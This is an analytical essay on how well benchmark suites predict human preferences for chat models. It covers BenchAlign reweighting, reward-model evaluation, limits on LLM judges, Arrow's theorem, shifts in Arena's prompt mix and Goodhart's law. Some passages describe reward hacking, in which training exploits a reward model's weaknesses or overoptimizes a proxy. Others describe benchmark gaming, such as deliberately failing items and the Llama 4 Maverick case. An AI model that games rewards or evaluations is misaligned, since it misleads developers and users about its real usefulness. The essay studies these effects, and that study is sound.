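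Weights can also become negative, so that a right answer lowers a model's score. Gutierrez and colleagues allow this because lower-ranked models pass some items more often than higher-ranked ones do, which is useful information. But a developer could then raise a model's score by making it fail those items.

### Predicting the order of larger models

The team started with the answers of 4,576 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark results, and kept the 4,364 models with complete data. They used 21,065 items from five benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA. In the hardest test, BenchAlign learned its weights from 3,852 models and then ranked 142 others, which all had more than 70 billion parameters and were larger than any of the 3,852.

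Reward models produced the target rankings by scoring each model's answers for qualities such as helpfulness. The table gives the rank correlation with each target for the 142 large models. The middle column shows whichever of the leaderboard's 52 individual tasks matches the target most closely.

| Target (reward model) | Equal weights | Best single task | BenchAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
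| Helpfulness (GPT-2) | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Honesty (ArmoRM) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Honesty (DPA) | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Verbosity (ArmoRM) | 0.10 | 0.36 | −0.04 |

For ArmoRM's helpfulness ranking, reweighting existing items raised pairwise ranking accuracy from 54% to 78%, but using one suitable task alone would have achieved much of this gain. For the GPT-2 target, reweighting 21,065 items did about as well as using that one task.

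The verbosity result in the last row matters because Arena's visitors reward long answers. A target based on real votes would probably partly reflect verbosity, which BenchAlign failed to predict here. Items that check only whether an answer is right contain little information about how verbose a model is.

BenchAlign did much better when the team held out a random tenth of the models instead of the largest ones, with correlations of 0.88 for ArmoRM's helpfulness ranking and 0.80 for GPT-2's. Gutierrez and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of models in training. Another likely reason is that the leaderboard contains many fine-tuned versions of the same base models, so a random split puts closely related models in both the training and test sets. The test on larger models is a better guide to how well the weights would work for a new generation of models.

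### A thousand models, or the right twenty

The team tested how much data BenchAlign needs by starting with the 100 smallest models and adding larger ones 100 at a time. When it was trained only on models with under a billion parameters, its predictions for models above 30 billion were no better than chance. Adding models improved the results up to about 1,000 models but helped little after that. BenchAlign also needed about 5,000 randomly chosen items.

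The number of items is easier to reduce. Other researchers have developed methods to find a small set of items that predicts a model's full benchmark score. When one of these methods, metabench, cut the items from 21,065 to 1,500, BenchAlign did as well as it had with the full set (0.68 with the smaller set and 0.67 with the full set, for models above 13 billion parameters).

BenchAlign can also work with far fewer training models, but the team identified the best ones only by comparing results on the test models. They sorted the models by size and trained BenchAlign on small groups of neighbours in the list. In most settings, the best group of 10 or 20 gave results within the margin of error of those from the full training set.

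This doesn't mean that a developer needs only 20 models, because the list contains hundreds of such groups and the best of them will look good partly by luck. For the GPT-2 target and models above 30 billion parameters, the winning ten had an average of 385 million parameters. Models that small are unlikely to be the best guide to models about a hundred times their size. Gutierrez and colleagues tried to identify good groups in advance from the models' families and generations, but couldn't with their data.

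### Rankings that no person made

BenchAlign's target rankings of the 4,364 models came from reward models rather than people, because human rankings of thousands of models don't exist. The team lists this among the study's limitations. The reward models scored answers to the prompts of IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, so BenchAlign predicted how a reward model would rank models on a narrow set of requests.

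ArmoRM and the GPT-2 reward model are both meant to measure helpfulness, but BenchAlign reached 0.71 with one and 0.33 with the other, using the same items and the same models. It would have done equally well with both if they had ranked the models alike, so at least one of them must be a poor guide to what people find helpful.

Reward models can rank chat models much as people do. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had reward models choose between answers in 16,038 Arena battles among 20 models. Athene-RM-70B agreed with only 67% of the individual votes, but its ranking of the 20 models correlated at 0.93 with the ranking by Arena visitors. It is still unknown whether the reward models behind BenchAlign's targets do as well on IFEval prompts.

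### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Those battles are part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that Frick and colleagues built for a different purpose, evaluating reward models. A reward model's main job is to guide training, so it should be judged by whether people like the chat model it helps to train. Running that test for every reward model would be too expensive, so the team ran it for nine and checked which cheaper measurements would have predicted the results.

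Each of the nine training runs started from the same chat model, Llama 3.1 8B, and used 8,000 prompts. Llama wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model scored them. The highest-scoring answer was labeled preferred, and a randomly chosen lower-ranked answer was labeled rejected. Training then made the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable. The nine resulting models were compared on Arena for six days in September 2024, together with some models that hadn't had this training, and 12,190 votes were collected.

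| Reward model used in training | Arena rating |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1,216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1,209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1,204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 1,200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1,189 |
| (Llama 3.1 8B without this training) | 1,178 |
| Skywork-8B | 1,176 |
| Skywork-27B | 1,173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1,173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1,172 |

Four of the nine reward models brought no improvement that voters could detect. ArmoRM, which supplied several of BenchAlign's targets, brought a gain of 11 points, within the margin of error.

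Overall, PPE reached a correlation of 0.77 with these ratings. The simplest measure, how often the reward model agreed with individual Arena votes, predicted them best. The ratings had almost no relation to how well a reward model's ranking of the 20 chat models matched the visitors' ranking.

Han and Kim's best judges ranked models well despite disagreeing with many individual votes, but being able to rank models doesn't help in training, because the reward model then compares answers written by the same model. Frick and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. They also found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest category predicted the result of training better than its average accuracy did, possibly because training exploits any weakness.

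Scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark for reward models, correlated negatively with the ratings. This is partly because the team chose nine models with high RewardBench scores. Those scores varied so little that range restriction would have hidden most of any real relation.

PPE's own correlation of 0.77 also needs some discounting. It comes from only nine reward models, so its 95% interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The team compared more than 70 combinations of measurement and category, so the highest correlation is probably partly due to luck. The best and worst trained models were only 44 points apart, so the best would win 56% of votes against the worst. Some of the researchers had also helped build Athene, which took the top two places.

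*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) raises the more basic objection that accuracy counts every wrong choice equally, even though errors affect training differently and some may do no harm. For example, misjudging which of two answers is better probably matters little if the model would almost never write either. Accuracy may therefore be a crude measure, even if it is the best of those PPE tried.

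### Reweighting with real people

*Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026), a study of voice assistants, comes closer to BenchAlign's goal because it used human ratings. Gan, Held and Yang collected 776 ratings of seven models, each given after a ten-minute spoken conversation, and ran the models on nearly 16,000 benchmark items. The plain benchmark scores correlated at 0.85 with people's average satisfaction.

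The team then used a form of linear regression to learn item weights from six models and predict the seventh, as Schaeffer and colleagues did when they used three Llama models to predict a fourth. The team reports a correlation of 0.978 with 100 well-chosen items, compared with 0.949 when reweighting the full benchmark.

These figures are inflated, as Gan and colleagues acknowledge, because they calculated each correlation over all seven models, including the six used to fit the regression. A regression with 100 weights can reproduce six ratings almost exactly. On the published ratings, a method that memorised those six and guessed their average for the seventh would score about 0.91 by the same calculation. The gain from learning about the items is therefore only the difference between 0.91 and 0.978, and it is based on seven models. In a separate check on held-out models, reweighted sets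 of more than ten items still did better than the unweighted scores.

Of the comments from dissatisfied participants, 42.8% mentioned robotic speech, while only 8.7% mentioned poor speech recognition. If no benchmark item measures how natural a voice sounds, reweighting can capture it only indirectly, through items that models with natural voices happen to pass.

Gutierrez and colleagues state the same limit in general terms, saying that reweighting works only if the benchmark already has some positive correlation with the target. Their results suggest that this is slightly too strict. With another reward model as the target, equal weights gave a correlation of −0.19 for models above 30 billion parameters, and BenchAlign raised it to 0.35. Some items can correlate positively with the target even when the total score correlates negatively. But 0.35 is still a weak correlation, and sometimes,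 as with the verbosity target, the benchmark has no useful signal to extract.

Weights that work well for one use may work less well for another. *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing tasks in online shops, learns weights for the parts of a grading rubric from people's choices between answers. On new queries, the weighted scores agreed with people's choices 85.2% of the time when all tasks shared one set of weights, 87.1% with one set per category, and 89.0% with one set per task. The gains are modest, and per-task weights require human judgements for every task.

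### Needing the votes to replace the votes

All these methods need a human ranking to build a substitute for it. Gutierrez and colleagues concede that it is unclear why anyone needs a new benchmark if a reliable ranking already exists. They present BenchAlign mainly as a tool for studying how far benchmarks fall short.

A developer can use votes on old models to set the weights, then use those weights to predict how people will judge new models. If 20 models with 1,000 votes each were enough to set the weights, the developer would need to collect 20,000 votes only once. Rating all 81 versions in RSI Arena with 1,000 votes each would have taken about four times as many.

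Nobody yet knows how to pick the 20 models, and without that knowledge BenchAlign needs about 1,000, more than twice as many as Arena's text leaderboard covers. The weights must also stay valid for new models, but correlation is lower on the split by size than on the random split, which suggests that the weights lose accuracy as models change.

An alternative is to collect some human votes on each new model and have an LLM judge supply the rest. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) examines how many human votes this saves.

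### At most twice the labels

Suppose a model gives good answers to 900 of 1,000 prompts. A judge rejects all 100 bad answers, but also 100 of the good ones. It agrees with people 90% of the time, yet it puts the model's success rate at 80%. To correct this, people can check a small sample of the answers:

estimate = judge's average on all answers + average of (human score − judge's score) on the checked answers

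If people accept 90 of 100 checked answers and the judge accepts 80, the correction adds ten percentage points. But the correction is itself uncertain, because it depends on a small sample. Dorner and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, no unbiased method can make human labels worth more than

1 / (1 − r²)

times their number, where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores for individual answers. In the example, r² is 0.44, so 100 human labels plus any number of verdicts are worth at most 180 human labels.

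Their main result is that r² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with people no more often than the model succeeds, so the factor is at most two. The limit arises in the example because the judge makes as many mistakes as the model. Half of the answers it rejects are therefore good, and a rejection is weak evidence about any particular answer.

This usually applies to a new leading model, which is likely to be better than the judge. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two, and often well below it, except when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express uncertainty helped a little. The possible saving is larger when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four.

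Using a judge's answers instead of human labels can rank a better model below a worse one. For example, suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, and model B gets the same 80 right and ten more. Scored against the judge's answers, model A gets 95 because it shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, while model B gets 90 because it shares only 10.

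The general formula gives an even smaller gain for single Arena votes. The judge that agreed best with voters in Han and Kim's experiment had a κ of 0.30. If its correlation with the votes was about the same, adding its verdicts would help about as much as collecting 10% more votes.

Yet that judge ranked nine models almost exactly as people did, without any correction. Both findings can hold because the limit applies to methods that stay unbiased whatever the judge's faults. A judge without a strong bias doesn't need correcting, but the same judge may be biased for or against the next model it scores.

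### Borrowing the correction from older models

The limit no longer applies if a developer is willing to assume something about the judge's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. If a judge accepts a share t of good answers and a share f of bad ones, and accepts a share a overall, the model's true success rate is

(a − f) / (t − f)

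In the example above, t is 0.89, f is 0 and a is 0.8, which gives the correct 90%. If the developer knew only that t was between 0.85 and 0.95, the answer would be anywhere from 84% to 94%, which is too wide a range to compare two leading models.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, learn the judge's errors from older models that both people and the judge have compared. Their method, ANCHOR, then places a new model on the human scale without any human votes on it. It assumes that

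P(judge prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c(θᵢ − θⱼ) + hᵢ − hⱼ))

Here θ is a model's human rating, c is how strongly the judge responds to differences in that rating, and h is how much the judge favors features such as the answer's length. Suppose c is 0.5 and the new model's longer answers add 0.3 to the log-odds that the judge prefers it. If the judge prefers the new model to an old one 70% of the time, the log-odds are 0.85. Subtracting 0.3 and dividing by 0.5 gives the new model a lead of 1.09 in human rating, so people should prefer it about 75% of the time.

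On Arena data, ANCHOR estimated models' human ratings and ranks more accurately than the competing methods. More verdicts from the judge make the new model's position relative to the old ones more precise, but only more human votes can remove the uncertainty in the old models' human ratings.

The method assumes that the judge treats new models as it treated old ones, apart from differences in the features the method measures. GPT-6 Luna's generous scores for Anthropic's models could break this assumption, since answer length and formatting may not explain them. A few hundred human votes on the new model would be a sensible way to check whether the old correction still fits.

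## Is there a reason of principle why no fixed set of tasks is enough?

Better items or weights might fix a suite that predicts people's preferences badly. But there are four arguments, which vary a good deal in strength, that some error would remain whatever a developer did. They are that item results leave out things people notice, that there is no neutral way to combine tasks that rank models differently, that people's requests change, and that a score becomes a worse guide once developers aim for it.

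### Results that leave out what people notice

If two models get the same result on every item in a suite, any formula or program that uses only those results must give them the same score, however it weights the items. Yet people may prefer one of the models 64% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points. The shared score is no better than chance at predicting which model they prefer. The best rating prediction based on it is halfway between the two actual ratings, which is 50 points off for each model.

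The same reasoning gives the error that remains for a whole set of models. Let v be the variance of human ratings among models with identical item results, averaged over all possible results. The best prediction for a model is then the mean rating of all models that share its results, and for any other prediction

average squared error = v + average of (prediction − best prediction)²

Reweighting the items can shrink only the second term. If V is the variance of the ratings across all models, the correlation between predictions and ratings can't exceed

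√(1 − v/V)

Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points, and the ratings of models with identical results still have a standard deviation of 50. The limit is √(1 − 2,500/10,000), or 0.87. If the models are more alike and their ratings have a standard deviation of only 60, the limit falls to 0.55.

In practice, no two models give identical results on thousands of items. But if the items where they differ are unrelated to why people prefer one model, weights fitted to those items won't help predict which model people will prefer in the next pair.

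Fine-tuning can produce models like this, because it can change tone, length and judgement while leaving right and wrong answers mostly as they were. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of Arena, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model three times, with the same amount of training but a different share of examples from Arena battles each time. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

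| Training examples from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

On the usual rating scale, going from 23.5% to 49.9% is a gain of about 205 points. The MMLU score fell by 0.6 points.

The judge was a language model, so this isn't direct evidence about people. Models with nearly equal totals can also have different item results, and some reweighting of MMLU's questions might have distinguished the three models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that a single component explained 67.1% of the variation in scores across benchmarks, but only 32.0% across their individual tasks, which suggests that item results contain more information than totals do. Some of the extra variety is probably noise, since one task is a less reliable measurement than an average of many.

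The argument is a proof for suites that record only whether answers are right or wrong, though it doesn't establish how large v is. It is much weaker against fixed sets of tasks in general. Arena-Hard's prompts are fixed too, but its scores reflected the difference that MMLU scores didn't, because the judge read whole answers. The more a suite records of what users see, the smaller v should be. It probably won't reach zero, since users also react to things that few suites test, such as how a model behaves in the tenth turn of a conversation.

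### Combining tasks that disagree

Most suites contain several tasks, whose separate rankings have to be combined into one. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats this as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores. Others use only the order of the models on each task and count how often each model beats the others.

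Counting wins has an odd consequence. Suppose five tasks rank three models as follows:

| Tasks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A | B | C |
| 4 and 5 | B | C | A |

With only models A and B, A beats B on three tasks out of five and ranks first. When model C is added, A has three wins over B and three over C, for a total of six. B has two wins over A and beats C on all five tasks, for a total of seven. B now ranks first, although nothing about A or B has changed.

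The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that problems like this can't be avoided entirely. Applied to benchmarks that use only the order of models, his theorem concerns four conditions:

1. No single task dictates the whole ranking.
2. A model that beats another on every task ranks above it.
3. The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.
4. The method works for any combination of task rankings.

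With three or more models, no method can meet all four conditions. Counting wins breaks the third. Deciding each pair by a majority of tasks meets the third, but it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking, as with the three groups of voters.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found such reversals in real results. They took the 15 most accurate models on MMLU's world history questions and averaged each model's ranks for accuracy, speed and brevity. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude dropped a place on speed. GPT-3.5 moved up to fourth and Claude fell to fifth. They found such reversals in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects. Accuracy, speed and brevity conflict with each other more than most tasks do, so a suite that measures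 only the quality of answers should produce fewer reversals.

Averaging scores avoids this particular problem, because a new model doesn't change anyone else's average. But the result then depends on how widely the scores on each task are spread:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 70 | 68 | 69 |

Suppose task 1 consists of yes/no questions, and someone replaces half of its answer key with coin flips. Every model now scores about 50% on that half. A's score falls to 65 and B's to 60, so A still leads on the task, but by five points instead of ten. The averages become 62.5 for A and 64 for B, which reverses their order.

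Zhang and Hardt used both kinds of change to measure how sensitive real benchmarks are. They searched for the label noise, or the set of added models, that would disturb a ranking most. They compared this with the benchmark's diversity, meaning how much its tasks disagree. For n tasks and m models,

diversity = 1 − 12Σ / (n²(m³ − m))

Each model has a rank total, the sum of its ranks over all the tasks, and Σ is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Diversity is 0 when every task gives the same ranking and close to 1 when the rankings are unrelated. In the five-task example, the rank totals are 9, 8 and 13, so Σ is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, and diversity is 1 − 168/600 = 0.72.

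| Benchmark | Diversity | Model pairs reversed by the worst label noise |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 0.13 | 12% |
| GLUE (language understanding) | 0.16 | 11% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, 2023 version | 0.82 | 54% |

Diversity and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96 among benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 among those that count wins. They are related because the final order depends on how much each task counts only when the tasks produce different rankings.

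The percentages in the table come from a worst-case search that could randomise up to about 99% of a task's labels, which is close to deleting the task. When Zhang and Hardt kept at least half of the labels intact, the worst noise reversed 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims to have the best model, still lists the relation between variety and stability as an open question.

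The problem goes away under some conditions. One is that the models can be put in an order where each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. For example, models might run from small and fast to large and accurate, with speed highest at one end and accuracy highest at the other. Majority decisions then can't produce a cycle, and adding a model can't reverse the order of two others. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and in 41% of them this condition held for every MMLU subject.

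Of the four arguments, this is the weakest objection to predicting human judgement. Arrow's theorem rules out a method that treats any set of rankings fairly, but a developer trying to match human votes isn't looking for one. The votes give the developer a reason to count some tasks more than others. Reweighting works only because the order of the models depends on the weights. If every task ranked them the same way, BenchAlign could hardly have improved on equal weights. The practical warning is only that an unweighted average over very different tasks still weights them equally, which probably nobody chose on purpose.

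### A target that moves

The mix of languages in Arena's prompts has changed over time. According to Singh and colleagues, 23.9% of prompts were in a language other than English in April 2023, and 43.5% were by January 2025. Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and had fallen to 6.2% by January 2025. A set of tasks fitted to the votes of March 2024 would have given Chinese far too much weight ten months later.

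The subjects of the prompts have also changed. In the spring and summer of 2025, about 26% of new prompts involved coding and 37% counted as hard. LMArena reports that both shares had grown substantially, while the shares for mathematics and creative writing had shrunk. The share of prompts that tested instruction following also fell, but Arena (2025) attributes this to a stricter program for classifying prompts.

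Use outside Arena may be moving in another direction. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) examined conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that the share about personal matters had risen steadily in all four countries since mid-2023. In Brazil, work fell from about half of conversations in early 2023 to about a fifth later. In the other three countries, the share of work has barely changed since mid-2024, so the recent growth in personal use must have come with a fall in the share of coursework. A developer who updated a suite to match Arena's growing share of coding might be taking it further from what these users want.

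Such a shift raises a model's overall win rate by h·d, where h is the increase in one kind of request's share of all prompts and d is how much higher the model's win rate is on those requests than on everything else. Suppose a model wins 70% of its battles in Russian and 50% in other languages. The growth in Russian prompts from 1% to 15.7% would raise its overall win rate by 0.147 × 20, or about 3 percentage points, which is equivalent to about 20 rating points. The top models on Arena are close enough that a shift like this could reorder them, but it would hardly affect the comparison between a leading model and a much weaker one.

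Votes from an earlier period can distort the human ranking too. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, with the mix shifting from the first kind to the second halfway through. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. When all four models stayed to the end, the ratings reflected the full mix. When D left at the halfway point, the ranking of the other three changed, because B kept its wins over D from the first kind of task and never faced D on the second, where D was stronger. Singh and colleagues chose the win rates to show the effect, so the simulation doesn't measure how large it is on Arena. Still, it means a developer can fit a suite perfectly to a human ranking that is out of date.

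People's standards have also risen. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tracked unchanged models and found that voters judged them more harshly month after month for more than a year. Experience explains part of this, since people who had voted more often were harsher. But accounting for the number of earlier votes reduced the trend among returning visitors by only about a fifth, and later newcomers had higher standards than earlier ones. Models across the whole platform improved greatly, yet the share of "both are bad" votes ended near where it had started.

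This matters less for predicting rankings than for predicting satisfaction. In 2024, voters picked the stronger of two models about as often at the end of the year as at the start. If everyone becomes harder to please but still prefers the same model, a suite that predicts the order remains accurate, but one that predicts how satisfied people will be does not. A rule such as "release the model when it scores 80" also becomes unreliable.

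The argument from change is therefore sound, but it shows only that a suite predicts people's judgments for a limited time. That time is shortest when the models being compared are nearly equal in quality. A developer can extend it by refitting the weights, which requires new votes.

### Scores that become targets

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart published the idea in 1975. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) traces the modern wording to a 1996 work by Hoskin.

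For chat models, the law covers at least two processes. When a developer chooses the version with the best score, part of that version's lead will be luck, which more measurement can correct. When a developer trains a model to score well, the model may learn ways to raise the score that users don't value, and more measurement doesn't help with this.

The size of the first effect depends on how uncertain the ratings are. Suppose a company tests 27 identical models with 1,000 votes each. By the earlier approximation of 347/√n, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points. The highest of 27 such ratings lies about two standard errors above the average, so the top-rated model would seem about 22 points better than it is.

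In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues identified 27 models that Meta had tested anonymously on Arena before launching Llama 4 in April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena. Companies could see the private scores and publish only the model they preferred. The paper's simulations of this practice show a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage, but only about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

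They also ran a small experiment on the real site. Two identical copies of an 8-billion-parameter Cohere model received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a 32-billion-parameter model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the simulated gains depended on a spread the critics had chosen arbitrarily, and that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It estimated that the best of 50 tests with 3,000 votes each would gain only about 11 points by luck, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in. The approximation above gives about 14 points for the same case, so Arena's figure is plausible. Arena added that if the versions really differ, choosing the one people like best is the purpose of a benchmark.

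Arena has the stronger argument in this part of the dispute, provided that the fresh votes arrive. Its rules of 30 April 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allow several private versions, but a score from before release remains preliminary until the public model has collected enough new votes. This removes the luck from the score, but not the effect of changes that please voters without making the model more useful.

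The critics were also concerned about training data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena battles, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received less than 30% between them. In their training experiment, Arena-Hard scores rose, which they took as a sign of what a company could gain from such data. Arena objected that Arena-Hard is a static test with an LLM judge, so the result doesn't establish a gain with its voters. Singh and colleagues read the flat MMLU scores as evidence of overfitting to Arena, but a model that has learned to handle real requests better could produce the same pattern, as InstructGPT did.

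### The Maverick episode

Llama 4 became the best-known case of a model made to suit Arena. On 5 April 2025, Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1,417 on the site (Willison, 2025). The downloadable model was a different version. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, and The Decoder, a news site, described the model's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

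Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to tighten its rules. The downloadable version came 32nd when Arena tested it. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. A company that wants a score before release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.

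Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted to the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, which reported the interview in January 2026.

Publishing one model's score beside another model's name is misleading, but a rule can forbid it, and it has little to do with Goodhart's law. The high score was real in the sense that visitors did prefer the experimental model's answers, and a suite that predicted votes perfectly would also have given that model a high score. Whether visitors were right to prefer those answers is a separate problem, which depends on how well votes measure usefulness.

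### Too much of a good reward

Training against a reward model allows a more controlled test of the second process. People can't judge every answer at every stage of training, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used one fixed reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges, and ordinary reward models as proxies for it. The experiment could then track the gold score as training raised a chat model's proxy score.

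It measured how far training had gone by the KL divergence, K, which is the average of

log(probability of an answer after training / probability before training)

over the answers that the trained model writes. K is zero when training has changed nothing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) sums up the result: the gold score at first rises roughly with the square root of K, and then declines.

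One simple curve with this shape is

gold score = √K − 0.1·K

It reaches 2.5 at K = 25 and falls back to zero by K = 100, while the proxy score may still be rising. A developer who saw only the proxy would think the model was still improving.

Later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Researchers still don't know how much adding preference data would help. The 2022 work described the effect of larger reward models more cleanly than the effect of more data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* still describes an accurate scaling law as a goal.

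The gold model stands in for people, and its preferences are probably simpler and more consistent than theirs, so the curve shouldn't be used to predict when a real model will start to get worse. But the curve's early rise, when moderate training towards an imperfect proxy helped, is as important as its later fall, when further training did harm.

Some LLM judges have failed more crudely, giving high scores to answers with no useful content. These cases don't show that scores are misleading for models whose developers never tried to exploit the judge.

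Goodhart's law is a good description of what happens when developers optimize for a score, but it isn't a theorem that every proxy must fail. The damage depends on how hard they optimize, how easily they can raise the score without helping users, and whether anyone checks the results against people's judgments, so the same suite can be trustworthy as an occasional test and nearly worthless as a training signal.

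### Imperfect suites that are still useful

The simplest reply to all four arguments is that suites do predict preferences to some extent. Because of the general ability factor, even a suite that doesn't measure tone can roughly predict them. The missing-information argument implies a limit on how accurate these predictions can be, but that limit may be well above zero.

Developers can also replace old items with new ones, which helps when users' requests change and when models have already seen the test. How well this works depends on how much the new items differ from earlier ones. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and found that roughly 75% of each day's prompts differed significantly from any prompt on an earlier day. Many of the duplicates were greetings. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the December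 2024 prompts in their own sample came back word for word in January 2025, so a company with the December prompts would have seen some of January's test.

Keeping a suite private prevents developers from training on its exact questions, but outsiders then can't check the items or the scoring. Secrecy protects less against broader imitation, since a developer can work out what sort of answer scores well without seeing the items. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises this risk for Arena, where models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site even though visitors write their own prompts.

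The third reply is that a proxy need only serve a stated use. A company that runs a cooking site doesn't need a suite that ranks models correctly for programmers, and it can fit the weights to its own users' votes. Combining the tasks is easier when there is one use to weigh them against, and fewer changes can make the suite out of date. The hard part is then choosing the use. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that "knowing what to hill-climb is hard", where hill-climbing means raising a score step by step.

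None of these replies shows that a perfect suite is possible. A fixed set of right-or-wrong results can't capture every preference, and no fixed weights will suit every group of users forever. But it doesn't follow that no suite is useful. Suppose a developer has 81 unfinished versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score. If scores and human ratings both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the expected gain in human rating over a version picked at random is r times the expected gain from picking the version people rate highest.

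| Correlation with human ratings | Expected gain over a random version (rating points) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 121 |
| 0.7 | 85 |
| 0.4 | 49 |

The table assumes that the versions' true ratings have a standard deviation of 50 points, about the spread in RSI Arena's second round. Even a correlation of only 0.4 would be worth 49 points, the difference between winning 50% and 57% of votes, and would require no new votes.

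The same suite can be useful for one decision and nearly useless for another. With a correlation of 0.7, it would put about 75% of all pairs of versions in the right order. Range restriction cuts this to 58% among versions whose scores are only a quarter as spread out. A developer could reasonably use the suite to discard most of the 81 versions, but not to choose between the last two.

Defending the stronger claim would require showing that no affordable suite beats a trivial predictor, such as model size or answer length. In RSI Arena's first round, answer length did slightly better than 12 benchmarks combined, but WildBench, which has a fixed set of tasks, did better than both.
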